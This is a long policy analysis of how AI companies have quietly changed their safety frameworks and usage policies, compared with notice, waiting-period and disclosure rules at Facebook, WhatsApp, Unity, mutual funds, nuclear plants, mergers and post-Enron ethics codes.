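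In February 2024, a month after OpenAI removed its military ban, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was concerned about companies that start using customers' data more freely, for example to train AI, and tell them only through a surreptitious and retroactive change to the terms of service or privacy policy. It had brought such cases before. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for renting out customers' personal information after promising not to and then rewriting its privacy policy.

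The warning addresses silent edits directly but fits the AI policy cases poorly. Gateway's customers had given the company their information relying on the old promise, so applying a new one to that information harmed them. OpenAI's customers didn't give up anything comparable because of the military ban, and most of the people the ban might have protected weren't customers. The FTC would have a better case against a company that kept advertising a safety promise to consumers after it stopped honoring the promise. The company could end the deception by changing the page, as it could under California's ban on misleading statements.

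### Proposals for stronger rules

After the incidents of summer 2026, California's governor asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, are much more demanding than SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The list does not include a duty to give notice before changing a framework.

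The first of these proposals could do more about silent edits than a notice duty would, because a company could not loosen a standard that the state had set. If a state agency adopted the standards as regulations, it would ordinarily have to give public notice and take comments before changing them, under California's version of the federal rulemaking procedure. Companies would still control any promises they made beyond the state's standards.

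Federal law could override all of this, since SB 53 yields to any federal statute that preempts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's approach as removing obstacles to AI development, while states continue to legislate. Anthropic has proposed a federal transparency law that would require only the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and protect whistleblowers. The company's outline contains no rule for changing a framework.

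### The companies' amendment clauses

In each generation of its RSP, Anthropic has said when it will publish changes. In version 1.0, from 2023, it promised to add updates to the document before implementing them. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public copy before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, it has promised to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date", and the current version, 3.4, keeps that wording.

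The new wording is slightly looser because it expressly allows publication on the day a change takes effect. The practical difference is small, since Anthropic could have met the older wording by publishing an hour ahead, and none of the versions set a minimum interval. But this clause governs how Anthropic may change its other promises, and the changelog doesn't mention the revision.

Anthropic also promises to record in the changelog what changed from the previous version. It has kept this promise unevenly. The entry for version 2.0, in October 2024, describes eleven separate changes. The entry for version 3.0, which replaced most of the policy, has only one sentence describing it as a comprehensive rewrite and another linking to a post with a summary. A reader who wants to know what happened to a particular rule has to compare the two versions.

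OpenAI's clearest clause on the timing of changes is in its governance framework. Several executives, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose updates, as can the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's lawyers then oversee the process and determine which updates are needed. Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It is unclear from the wording whether either body can block a change. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days of the update.

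OpenAI gives itself as much time to publish a policy change as California allows, and it does so in a document the state can enforce. Anthropic promises to publish changes by the date they take effect, but that promise is in its voluntary policy, which the state probably can't enforce. If a company copied Anthropic's sentence into its legal framework, publication by the effective date would become enforceable, though the company still wouldn't have to give advance notice.

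### Which rule would have covered which edit

The table applies SB 53 to the main edits as though the law had been in force and had covered each company. Each deadline is 30 days after the edit. The table leaves out the EU Code because it would have covered the same safety frameworks, with a shorter deadline for telling the regulator. None of the edits changed how a company used consumers' data, so the FTC's warning would not clearly have applied.

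SB 53 would have covered the changes to safety frameworks but not the edits about military work. The companies published the new frameworks well before the law would have required, so its main effect would have been to make them justify each material change. That would have helped most in April 2025, when OpenAI published a complete new framework without explaining its weaker promise on fine-tuned models.

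| Edit | Date | Rule that would have covered it | Disclosure due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | January 10, 2024 | None for the edit itself; SB 53 would require a list of current restrictions with the next frontier model | The next model release |
| Google drops its list of AI uses it would not pursue | February 4, 2025 | None | No deadline |
| Anthropic removes its 2023 White House commitments from its website | By March 6, 2025 | None | No deadline |
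| OpenAI narrows its promise to test fine-tuned models | April 15, 2025 | SB 53, if the change was material | May 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | May 14, 2025 | RSP version 2.2; SB 53, if the RSP counts as a legal framework | Before the change took effect (RSP); June 13, 2025 (SB 53) |
| OpenAI says its misalignment safeguards also depend on long-range autonomy | February 2026 | SB 53, if this was a material change and not just an interpretation | Early March 2026 |
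| Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | February 24, 2026 | The RSP's own clause; SB 53, if the RSP counts as a legal framework | February 24, 2026 (RSP); March 26, 2026 (SB 53) |
| Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | July 8, 2026 | The RSP's own clause; SB 53, if the RSP counts as a legal framework | July 8, 2026 (RSP); August 7, 2026 (SB 53) |

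## Company policy changes that were announced in advance

Google and OpenAI removed their military pledges without warning, so neither case shows what critics would have achieved with a month to organize. Companies outside AI provide better evidence. Several have announced changes to their terms well before the changes took effect, which gave angry customers time to fight back.

Online services usually change their terms by "notice and consent", in which the company publishes the new text and either asks users to accept it or treats continued use as agreement. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, call this the most common privacy practice on social media, despite its known inadequacies. They study an exception, the three years in which Facebook let users vote on policy changes.

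### Facebook's votes

Facebook set up its voting system after users objected to a silent edit. In February 2009 users noticed that the company had rewritten its terms of service, apparently to keep rights over their photos and posts after they closed their accounts. The privacy group EPIC reports in *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) that 150,000 users formed a group against the new terms and that Facebook withdrew them.

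On February 26, Facebook (2009) published drafts of a set of principles and of a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, which would replace its terms of use, and took comments until March 29. It promised to republish the drafts with any changes, summarize the most common and significant comments, and respond where appropriate. Users would then vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes would also go through a comment period. Under the Statement's amendment clause, quoted in openDemocracy's *E pluribus Facebook*, users would get a vote on any change that drew more than 7,000 comments.

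On paper, this was stronger than the procedure US agencies follow, since agencies must consider comments but don't have to hold a referendum. Facebook did keep a large exemption for its decisions about products and when to launch them, as long as they complied with the two documents.

The first vote took place in April 2009. Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that 0.32% of users had voted shortly before the polls closed, and that about 75% of them preferred the new documents. Meeting the threshold would have taken about 60 million voters. Facebook said it would ignore the threshold this time and adopted the documents, which was easy to do because the voters had agreed with it.

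The newspaper partly blamed the low turnout on the documents, because the old and new versions overlapped so much that voters had to read them side by side or consult a confusing third document that explained some of the changes. The newspaper estimated that working out what the vote was about took an hour. A copy with the changes marked would have saved voters much of that time.

Facebook held a second vote in June 2012, on changes it had first proposed in March. Elliot Schrage, its vice president for communications and public policy, announced the vote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012). By then Facebook had more than 900 million users, so the threshold had risen to about 270 million voters. The Daily Dot reported that 342,632 people voted, or 0.038% of users.

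On November 21, 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that basing votes on the number of comments had rewarded quantity over quality. He also noted that Facebook was now a public company that answered to regulators around the world. The same package changed the policy on how Facebook used people's data, including how it shared information with affiliated companies such as Instagram, which it had bought that year.

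Facebook users had seven days to comment on the proposed changes. They posted more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a final vote from December 3 to 10. Of 668,872 voters, 589,141 (88%) wanted to keep the existing documents (Schrage, *Our Site Governance Vote*, 2012). A binding result required about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook adopted the changes the day after voting ended, 20 days after proposing them.

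EPIC and another advocacy group, the Center for Digital Democracy, had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asking him to withdraw the proposal. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported EPIC's complaint that the 30% threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet. Because the threshold was a percentage of a growing user base, the number of votes needed had also increased fivefold since 2009.

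Comments had more effect than votes, at least by Facebook's account. In June 2012 Schrage said the company had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made "dozens of substantive changes in response", though he did not list them. In December he said that comments and talks with regulators had led Facebook to add language on sharing data with affiliates and on privacy controls. The added language clarified the proposals, but Facebook still went ahead with the sharing.

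Facebook followed its own procedure to abolish the votes. It gave notice, took comments, held the vote its rules required, and then relied on the turnout clause to disregard the outcome. An AI company that voluntarily adopted a notice period could likewise remove it by giving notice.

### WhatsApp's privacy notice

Facebook also owned WhatsApp, which had about two billion users when it announced new terms in early January 2021. WhatsApp told users in the app to accept the terms by February 8 or lose access to their accounts. Users had about a month's notice but no way to comment or vote on the terms.

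The new text mainly concerned messages between users and businesses, some of which stored their chats with Facebook. WhatsApp had shared some account data with Facebook, its parent company, since 2016. Personal messages remained encrypted, but many users thought the notice meant that Facebook would soon read their chats. The ultimatum made the misunderstanding worse because people had to agree to a long legal document that they could not easily compare with the old one.

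Users responded by installing rival apps. Telegram said on January 12 that 25 million people had joined in 72 hours, and Signal received so many new users that its service briefly failed. Turkey's competition authority opened an investigation, and India's technology ministry asked WhatsApp to withdraw the update.

On January 15 WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May 15 and promised that nobody would lose an account on February 8. In May it dropped the threat to delete accounts. It first said that people who kept refusing would gradually lose features, then gave up that plan too, but it did not withdraw the new terms.

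Users therefore gained three extra months and a softer penalty for refusing, though WhatsApp kept the policy. The rush to download rival apps probably influenced the delay, since WhatsApp announced it within days. But most people who tried a rival such as Signal could keep WhatsApp too, and had reason to because their friends were on it, so the company risked less than the download figures suggest.

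In March 2023, after complaints from consumer groups, WhatsApp agreed with EU authorities to explain future changes more clearly and to make refusing them as easy as accepting them. In November 2024, India's competition regulator fined Meta (formerly Facebook) about $25 million for how WhatsApp had imposed the 2021 policy, and Meta appealed.

### Unity's runtime fee

Unity sells a game engine, the software that studios use to build and run video games. On September 12, 2023, it announced that from January 1, 2024, it would charge studios a "runtime fee" of up to 20 cents each time someone installed a game made with its engine, once the game had passed certain revenue and installation thresholds. The fee also applied to games already released. Unity gave 111 days' notice, more than any other company discussed here.

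The length of the notice did little to calm developers, who objected mainly to the terms. A studio can choose another engine for its next game, but it can't easily rebuild a game already on sale. Developers had priced their games without expecting to pay per installation, and they did not trust Unity to count installations accurately.

Some studios threatened to move to other engines. A group of mobile game companies switched off Unity's advertising services in their games, which immediately reduced Unity's income.

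On September 22, ten days after the announcement, Unity published new terms that exempted users of its free version and limited the fee to games made with a version of the engine due in 2024 or later. Studios could pay 2.5% of their revenue instead, if that was lower. Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, left in October. In September 2024 the company canceled the fee for games and raised its subscription prices, so studios still paid more but could predict how much.

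The dispute also drew attention to an earlier silent edit. In 2019, after a quarrel with a company that ran online games on its engine, Unity promised that developers could stay on the terms that came with their version of the software. It also set up a public GitHub page that recorded every change to those terms. Unity dropped the promise from its terms earlier in 2023, and that September developers found that the page was gone too.

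Unity said it had removed the page because few people looked at it. That may be true, but a record of old terms matters mostly in a dispute and can go unread for years before one. Developers found the old wording in web archives and quoted it against the company. In its September 22 revision, Unity again let developers keep the terms that applied to their version, as long as they did not upgrade.

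Unity therefore gave generous notice of the fee, but it had already weakened developers' most important protection by dropping a promise, without any notice that they remembered. A rule requiring notice only of price changes would not have covered this. Under the 30-day rule, dropping the promise would have been a substantive change that Unity had to mark up and explain.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's notice periods

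Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a fixed notice period for changes to its usage policy, but both have recently given about a month. Anthropic published its latest policy 35 days before it took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the previous version on August 15, 2025, 31 days before it took effect on September 15.

Anthropic gave consumers 30 days' notice of a new version of its privacy policy, published on June 8, 2026, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026).

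Anthropic's practice before 2025 is less clear. Rijo lists earlier versions of the usage policy that took effect on September 15, 2023, June 6, 2024, and June 26, 2024. The last two are 20 days apart, so Anthropic could have given a month's notice of the June 26 version only by announcing it before the June 6 version took effect. A help page from that period, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, summarizes "recent changes" but gives no effective date.

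OpenAI has been less consistent, giving 30 days' notice of its November 2026 policy but none before it deleted its ban on military use in January 2024.

Both companies give less notice of changes to their safety frameworks than of changes to their usage rules. This makes commercial sense, because customers need time to adapt to a new usage rule but don't have to adapt when the RSP changes.

During the 35-day notice period in 2026, Anthropic showed the new text on its main policy page under the heading "Effective November 12, 2026". The text still in force was behind a link marked "Previous Version". A customer who opened the page in October and missed the heading would have read rules that did not yet apply.

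### Comments on usage policies

Anthropic says feedback has influenced its policies. In June 2024 its policy banned using Claude to promote any candidate, party or issue, or to lobby officials. When the company loosened this in 2025, it said users had told it that the blanket approach also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2025 version still banned targeting voters and campaigns. In 2026 Anthropic removed the ban on personalized vote targeting, in an update it said was partly a response to customer feedback.

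In these cases, users commented on rules already in force rather than on drafts, and Anthropic considered their views when it wrote the next version. This process favors customers because they notice when a rule stops them from doing something. People who benefit from a ban on voter targeting are unlikely to notice it or write to Anthropic in support of it.

Objections do not appear to have changed the 2026 text between its publication and its effective date. Much of the early coverage concerned a new rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which the A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked. The same words appear in the Anthropic policy now in force.

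Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reported that Anthropic would enforce the rule mainly by letting Claude end abusive conversations, and had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. A comment period might have settled that question. The final policy does not address repeat offenders specifically, but its general enforcement paragraph lets Anthropic suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation. Under the previous version, as Rijo points out, Anthropic would act if it learned of a violation, so the new wording lowers the bar for enforcement.

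Anthropic announced its 2025 policy changes without a marked-up copy, so readers have to find both versions and compare them to see what changed. It said the new wording on police work did not change what was allowed or prohibited. The June 2024 policy had banned all official law enforcement uses except back-office work and some analysis, such as searches for missing persons. The current policy bans a list of specific uses, along with any law enforcement application that harms people's liberty or rights. Police uses on neither list now appear to be allowed, whereas the 2024 text ruled them out by default. Anthropic may regard the two policies as equivalent in practice.

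The waiting period may have helped people other than customers by keeping the ban on personalized vote targeting in force through the US midterm elections on November 3. If Anthropic had applied the new policy on the day it was published, campaigns could have used Claude for such targeting in the last 26 days before the vote, subject to the policy's rules on deception and privacy. Anthropic has not said that it chose the date for this reason. Any benefit depended on Anthropic enforcing the old ban, which outsiders can't check.

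### What made companies give way

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) divides voice into two kinds. "Affective" voice is an attempt to persuade whoever holds power, such as a petition or an angry post. "Effective" voice has a binding result under known rules, as a vote usually does.

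Nearly all the objections to these changes expressed disapproval but carried no power over the outcome. Facebook's votes appeared to give users that power, but the turnout threshold made them advisory, and the company decided for itself whether to waive the threshold.

The table compares cases with a reasonable record of what objectors did. It includes Meta's October 2026 terms for business customers, in which Meta removed a sentence on scraping websites. It leaves out Anthropic's 2025 update and OpenAI's 2026 update because reactions to them are poorly documented.

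| Change | Notice | Who objected | Their power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's new terms, 2009 | 30-day comment period, then a vote | About a quarter of voters | Advisory vote | Kept |
| Facebook ends user votes, 2012 | 20 days | 589,141 voters; privacy groups | Advisory vote; appeals to regulators | Kept, with clarifications |
| WhatsApp's privacy terms, 2021 | About a month, then extended by three | Users; several governments | Moving to rivals; investigations and fines | Delayed; penalty for refusing dropped; terms kept |
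| Unity's runtime fee, 2023 | 111 days | Game studios | Changing engines; switching off Unity's ads | Softened in 10 days; dropped after a year |
| Meta's commercial terms, 2026 | At least 15 days | Legal experts; news publishers | Bad publicity; possible lawsuits | Disputed sentence dropped |
| Anthropic's usage policy, 2026 | 35 days | Commentators, mainly on the cruelty rule | Ridicule | Cruelty rule kept word for word |

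Objectors who could cost the company money won more concessions than those who could only complain. Unity's studios won the most because they were businesses that could withhold income immediately and take their next project elsewhere. WhatsApp's users, who could leave only if their friends came too, won a delay. Facebook's users had almost no alternatives in 2012, and they got some clarifying language after 88% of voters objected.

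The power of the objectors doesn't fully explain why companies back down, though. In February 2009 Facebook's users had no vote and few alternatives, yet the company withdrew its new terms within weeks. Meta deleted its sentence on scraping two days after a critical article, before anyone had sued. Neither company gave up much. Meta said it had never intended the broad reading, and Facebook could run its business on its old terms. Unity needed more revenue and gave way only under much heavier pressure. So a company's response seems to depend both on what objectors can do to it and on how much it wants the change.

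OpenAI wanted to work with the Pentagon when it deleted its military ban, and the people with most reason to object were mostly not large customers. Its staff might have had more power. A letter from Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven in 2018, though a similar letter failed in 2026. Frey and Schneider cite a comparable revolt at the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators together forced out the chief executive. By refusing to work, staff who care about third parties can put pressure on a company without being its customers.

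The length of the notice seems to have mattered less than whether there was any. WhatsApp and Unity gave way within about two weeks of announcing their changes, even though Unity's customers had more than three months left, so a 30-day notice period would have been long enough. Advance notice also made it easier for the companies to retreat, because neither had to refund fees or restore deleted accounts. But protests can succeed without notice, as in 2009, when Facebook reversed terms that were already in force.

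This is a sample of only six changes, four of them from the company now called Meta. They are also well known because people publicly objected to them. Most notices pass without organized opposition, so a random sample would probably contain far fewer concessions. The effect of notice also can't be separated from the effect of publicity in these cases, because the companies that gave notice also received the most attention.

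A more serious problem is that nearly all the objectors were defending their own interests, such as their photos, their chats or their income, which gave them strong reasons to act. Loosening an AI usage policy usually benefits customers by letting them do more, while the risk falls on people who may never have used the product and so may have no account to cancel. Anthropic's 2026 update, for example, gave campaigns a new use of Claude and removed a protection for voters, but much of the early public argument was about whether people should be allowed to insult a chatbot.

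## Industries where companies must give notice or wait

WhatsApp and Unity chose how long to wait before their new terms took effect, but in some industries the law sets the requirements. US mutual funds, credit card issuers and European online marketplaces must warn customers before changing certain rules, so that customers have time to leave. Nuclear plant operators and merging companies must go to a government agency first, so that the agency has time to object. US public companies must disclose changes to their code of ethics to investors within days of making them.

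| Who | What changes | Notice or deadline | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mutual funds | The investment policy that a fund's name implies | 60 days before | Sell the shares |
| US credit card issuers | Significant terms, including interest rates | 45 days before | Close the account; reject some changes |
| Online platforms in the EU | Terms for business users | At least 15 days before | End the contract |
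| US nuclear plants | Emergency plan, if the change makes it less effective | Approval before | Refuse permission |
| US nuclear plants | Emergency plan, other changes | 30 days after | Inspect and penalize |
| Large US mergers | Ownership | Usually 30 days before | Sue to block the deal |
| US public companies | Ethics code for top officers, including waivers | Four business days after | Sell the shares; question the board |

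### Customers who can leave

A US mutual fund whose name suggests a particular kind of investment, such as clean energy, must adopt a policy of keeping at least 80% of its assets in that kind of investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, requires most funds either to make this policy "fundamental", meaning that only a shareholder vote can change it, or to promise shareholders 60 days' notice of any change. The SEC broadened the rule in *Investment Company Names* (2023) but kept the notice period, as the law firm Vedder explains in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Fund Names Rule*.

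Notice can replace a vote here because mutual fund investors can sell their shares on any business day. The SEC is stricter about closed-end funds that aren't listed on an exchange, since their investors may have no easy way to sell. These funds need a shareholder vote to change their policy, unless they give notice, offer to buy back shares at full value, and buy out everyone who accepts.

Credit card issuers must give 45 days' written notice before they raise interest rates or make other significant changes. Congress set this period in 2009. The Federal Reserve wrote the first rules, and the current ones are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Subsequent disclosure requirements*. Cardholders who owe money can't always leave within 45 days, so the rules also let them reject some changes before those changes take effect. Customers lose this right if they are more than 60 days behind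 on payments, according to a post on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), still in force in September 2026, protects businesses that reach consumers through online marketplaces and app stores. Under Article 3(2), which EU Monitor reproduces, a platform must tell these businesses about a proposed change to its terms and wait before applying it. The notice period must be proportionate to the change and last at least 15 days. legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation [EU]* lists two exceptions, for legal obligations and for unforeseen, imminent cybersecurity risks. A business that dislikes the new terms can end its contract.

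This regulation is the closest of these laws to the 30-day rule, because the old terms bind the platform during the wait and the emergency exception is narrow. Unlike the 30-day rule, it also makes a change without notice void, so a seller could ask a court to ignore the change without waiting for a regulator to act. An AI company could offer its customers the same protection in their contracts.

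Any of these arrangements would help a developer whose product a new usage policy forbids, but not outsiders who object to a loosening edit.

### Emergency plans at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's emergency plan sets out how the operator would respond to an accident, including how it would alert the authorities and the public. The operator writes and updates the plan, much as an AI company does with its safety framework, but the plan is mandatory. Under *Emergency plans* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't issue an initial operating license without finding reasonable assurance that the operator can protect people in an emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the rules for changing the plan a condition of every operating license.

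Those rules depend on what the change does:

- If a change doesn't make the plan less effective, the operator can put it into effect at once. It must send the NRC a report with a summary of its analysis within 30 days.
- If a change does make the plan less effective, the operator must get the NRC's approval before making it. Until then, it has to follow the old plan.

The operator must also keep a record of every change until its license ends. According to an NRC (2009) notice, operators must request approval by applying to amend their license. An application normally leads to a public notice and a chance for people affected by the change to request a hearing.

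California's SB 53 gives AI companies 30 days after any material change to a safety framework to publish it. The nuclear rules allow operators to report a change afterward only if it doesn't weaken their safeguards, and they require the longest wait for changes that do. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, waives the final wait before a rule takes effect if the rule lifts a restriction.

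The NRC's definitions would be useful in a rule for AI companies. Its newer licensing rules, as published in the eCFR in 2026, define a change as any modification of, addition to or removal from the plan, so deleting a sentence counts even if the operator sees it as tidying up. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function, defined as a capability or resource needed to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency. Under a similar test, Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, would probably have counted as reducing effectiveness. Anthropic would then have had to meet the old standard when it launched Claude Opus 4 or wait for permission.

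The weak point is that the operator first judges which group a change belongs to. The 2009 notice had to clarify what a "decrease in effectiveness" meant and offer a method for evaluating proposed changes. The NRC then revised its emergency plan requirements in a 2011 rule. Operators still have more reason than AI companies to judge carefully, because the NRC can inspect their analysis afterward and knows what a good plan must contain.

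The 2011 rule also shows how a regulator can make voluntary promises harder to withdraw. Operators had voluntarily followed certain measures to protect plants against attacks since a 2005 bulletin, and the rule made those measures mandatory (NRC, 2011).

Prior approval takes time and staff, and some people want to end it. The NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a marked-up version of the rule, would let operators make every change without asking first and keep the paperwork for later inspection. The newer licensing rules, however, still refer to changes made both with and without the NRC's prior approval.

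### The waiting period for mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. The wait is 15 days if the buyer makes a cash offer directly to shareholders. If the agencies request more information, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it and a further period has passed. Companies that close the deal early can be fined for each day of the violation.

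The agencies have to ask a court to stop a merger, and the wait gives them time to prepare a case. Congress required the wait because a merger is hard to undo once the companies have combined their staff, factories and customer lists.

Some decisions at AI companies are equally hard to undo. A company can't recall model weights it has released to the public, but it can restore a deleted sentence in its usage policy in an afternoon. The argument for a waiting period is therefore stronger for releases and contracts than for the policies that govern them. Merger law already applies the waiting period to the deal itself, so merging companies can't avoid it by leaving their published policies unchanged.

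### Ethics codes after Enron

The energy company Enron's code barred employees from profiting from a business that traded with it, unless the chief executive determined that this would not harm the company. In 1999 and 2000, Enron's board approved three waivers so that Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, could set up private investment funds that did business with Enron. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 107-70*, a report on the board's role in Enron's collapse, found that the funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

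The board gave the first waiver little thought, approving it in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant. The waiver let Fastow negotiate with his own employer while helping to run its finances.

Enron's board waived the company's code of ethics so that its chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The code itself didn't change, so a law that covered only amendments would have missed the waiver. Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the scandal, therefore requires companies to disclose both changes to and waivers of their code of ethics for senior financial officers. *Senate Report 107-205*, on the Senate bill, argues that investors have a "legitimate interest in knowing" whether a company holds its financial officers to ethical standards.

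The SEC's (2003) detailed rule doesn't require a company to have a code of ethics, but a company without one must say so and explain why. A company with a code must report any substantive amendment that affects its chief executive or its top finance and accounting officers. For a waiver, it must also name the officer and give the date. The SEC first proposed a deadline of two business days, temporarily adopted five, and later confirmed four in its corrections.

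The rule defines a waiver as the company's approval of "a material departure" from the code, and an implicit waiver as the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of such a departure. The second definition stops a company from avoiding disclosure simply by ignoring a breach.

A company can post these disclosures on its website instead of filing them with the SEC, but only if it said in its last annual report that it would do so and gave the web address. It must leave each notice up for at least 12 months and keep a copy for five years. Investors therefore know where to look, which readers of AI policies often don't.

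The Nasdaq stock exchange also requires listed companies to have a code of conduct that covers all directors, officers and employees and has a means of enforcement, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Amends Rules For Waivers To Code Of Conduct* (2023). The board or one of its committees must approve any waiver.

The SEC's requirement to disclose a code of ethics was still in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Code of ethics*). It may change, because it belongs to a larger set of disclosure rules that SEC chair Paul Atkins opened for public comment in January (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

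This rule applies to the officers' ethics code at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because Alphabet is a US public company. It doesn't cover Google's AI Principles, which Google amended on February 4, 2025, in a blog post that left out the nature of the amendment. If the rule had covered them, Google would have had to report that by February 10.

### How companies responded

The law professor Usha Rodrigues warned in *From Loyalty to Conflict* (2009) that the rule could backfire. If a company has to publish every waiver, it can avoid embarrassment by weakening its code until it has nothing to waive.

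Rodrigues and Stegemoller then tested this in *Placebo Ethics*. In a random sample of 200 public companies, they found one waiver disclosed over five years. Other rules also require companies to disclose some of their dealings with their own executives, so the researchers could check for omissions. They identified 33 cases in which a company appeared to have broken the waiver rule. In another 70, the code had been weakened so much that it no longer forbade the kind of conflict of interest that had occurred at Enron.

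The 103 other cases make it unlikely that there were few waivers mainly because companies had stopped approving such conflicts. The reason the codes were weak is less clear, since some companies may have preferred flexible wording for reasons unrelated to the disclosure rule.

Across all public companies, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only 36 waivers filed with the SEC in the six years after the law passed. Share prices generally didn't react to them. The researchers took this as a sign that companies disclosed harmless waivers and dealt with the troubling ones less openly. According to *Placebo Statutes*, a reply in the same law review, their account showed that companies didn't comply with the letter or spirit of the rule and that the SEC's rules were unclear.

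In *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K*, Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues examined a much larger set, all 2,121 SEC filings about ethics codes from 2004 to 2020. Routine updates and clarifications became the most common type. Filings that disclosed waivers or major changes were longer and harder to read. Share prices again did not react significantly, but trading volume and volatility did. Some investors probably paid attention but may have disagreed about what the news meant.

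The definition of a waiver leaves another gap. If a code bars officers from having outside interests "unless the board approves", a company can argue that an approved interest doesn't depart from the code. Two Enron directors made a similar argument to the Senate, saying that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it. The Senate report noted that all three presentations to the board had included a request for a waiver.

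The exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies leave the same gap, since either company could say that a permitted military use follows its policy. A rule about waivers would have to cover exceptions that the policy allows.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt several of these features voluntarily, without a license or regulator. They could count every deletion as a change and keep a written analysis of whether each edit weakens a safeguard. They could say in advance where notices will appear and how long they will stay up. They could also publish a list of exceptions, with the date of each one and the rule it relaxes. Some government contracts would prevent a company from naming the customer, but it could often still disclose that it had granted an exception.

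Prior approval is harder to copy. The NRC can refuse a change because operators need a license, and it can judge the change because regulations set out what a plan must achieve. Antitrust agencies can sue over a merger because the law forbids deals that may substantially lessen competition. An official given 30 days' notice that OpenAI planned to drop its ban on military uses would have had no comparable legal ground to object, because no law required the ban. If California adopts the baseline safety standards that its experts proposed in November 2026, the state could compare safety frameworks with them, but it would still have no such standards for usage policies.

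Standards also make it harder for a company to respond to a disclosure duty by promising less. A nuclear operator can't escape the rules on changes by writing a thinner emergency plan, because the plan would lose the NRC's approval. A public company can write a weaker ethics code, and the 70 cases in the *Placebo Ethics* sample suggest that many have one. AI companies are in between, because SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but little of what it must say about them. A strict notice rule could therefore encourage vaguer frameworks, in which few edits would count as substantive changes.

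Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed dropping the waiver rule and making companies immediately disclose any transaction with a top executive, whatever their ethics codes said. A similar law for AI might require a company to report its first contract for weapons targeting, or the release of a highly capable model without outside testing. The company couldn't avoid that duty by editing its policy or keeping it vague. Legislators would have to choose the events in advance and would miss some risks that a company's own policy might have covered.

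## Studies of notice-and-comment rulemaking in government

The comment period in the 30-day rule comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and researchers have spent about three decades measuring the effects of that procedure at US agencies. Their evidence is much better than anything available on AI companies, which rarely invite comments on a draft policy. But some of the findings would not apply to companies, because only agencies can lose in court for ignoring comments.

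### How much comments change rules

Studies usually compare a proposed rule with the final version and check whether the changes match what commenters asked for. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final text and that other comments did not.

Researchers can now use language models to compare thousands of rules. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, and split the rules into single provisions, such as a requirement to file a report. They could match the proposed and final texts in 6,954 rulemakings. In those, agencies kept about half of the proposed provisions unchanged, modified 8% and dropped the rest.

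When an agency modified a provision, it adopted language directly from 10.8% of the matching comments and took up the commenter's point in its own words in another 11.8% of cases. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. These figures cover only comments on provisions that changed, so a commenter's chance at the outset of having a suggestion adopted is much lower.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings in more detail, using 70,075 public comments. They also found that about half of the proposed obligations survived unchanged. But they counted fewer than 2% as dropped, compared with more than 40% of provisions in the larger dataset, so the two methods probably differ on when a rewritten requirement still counts as the same one.

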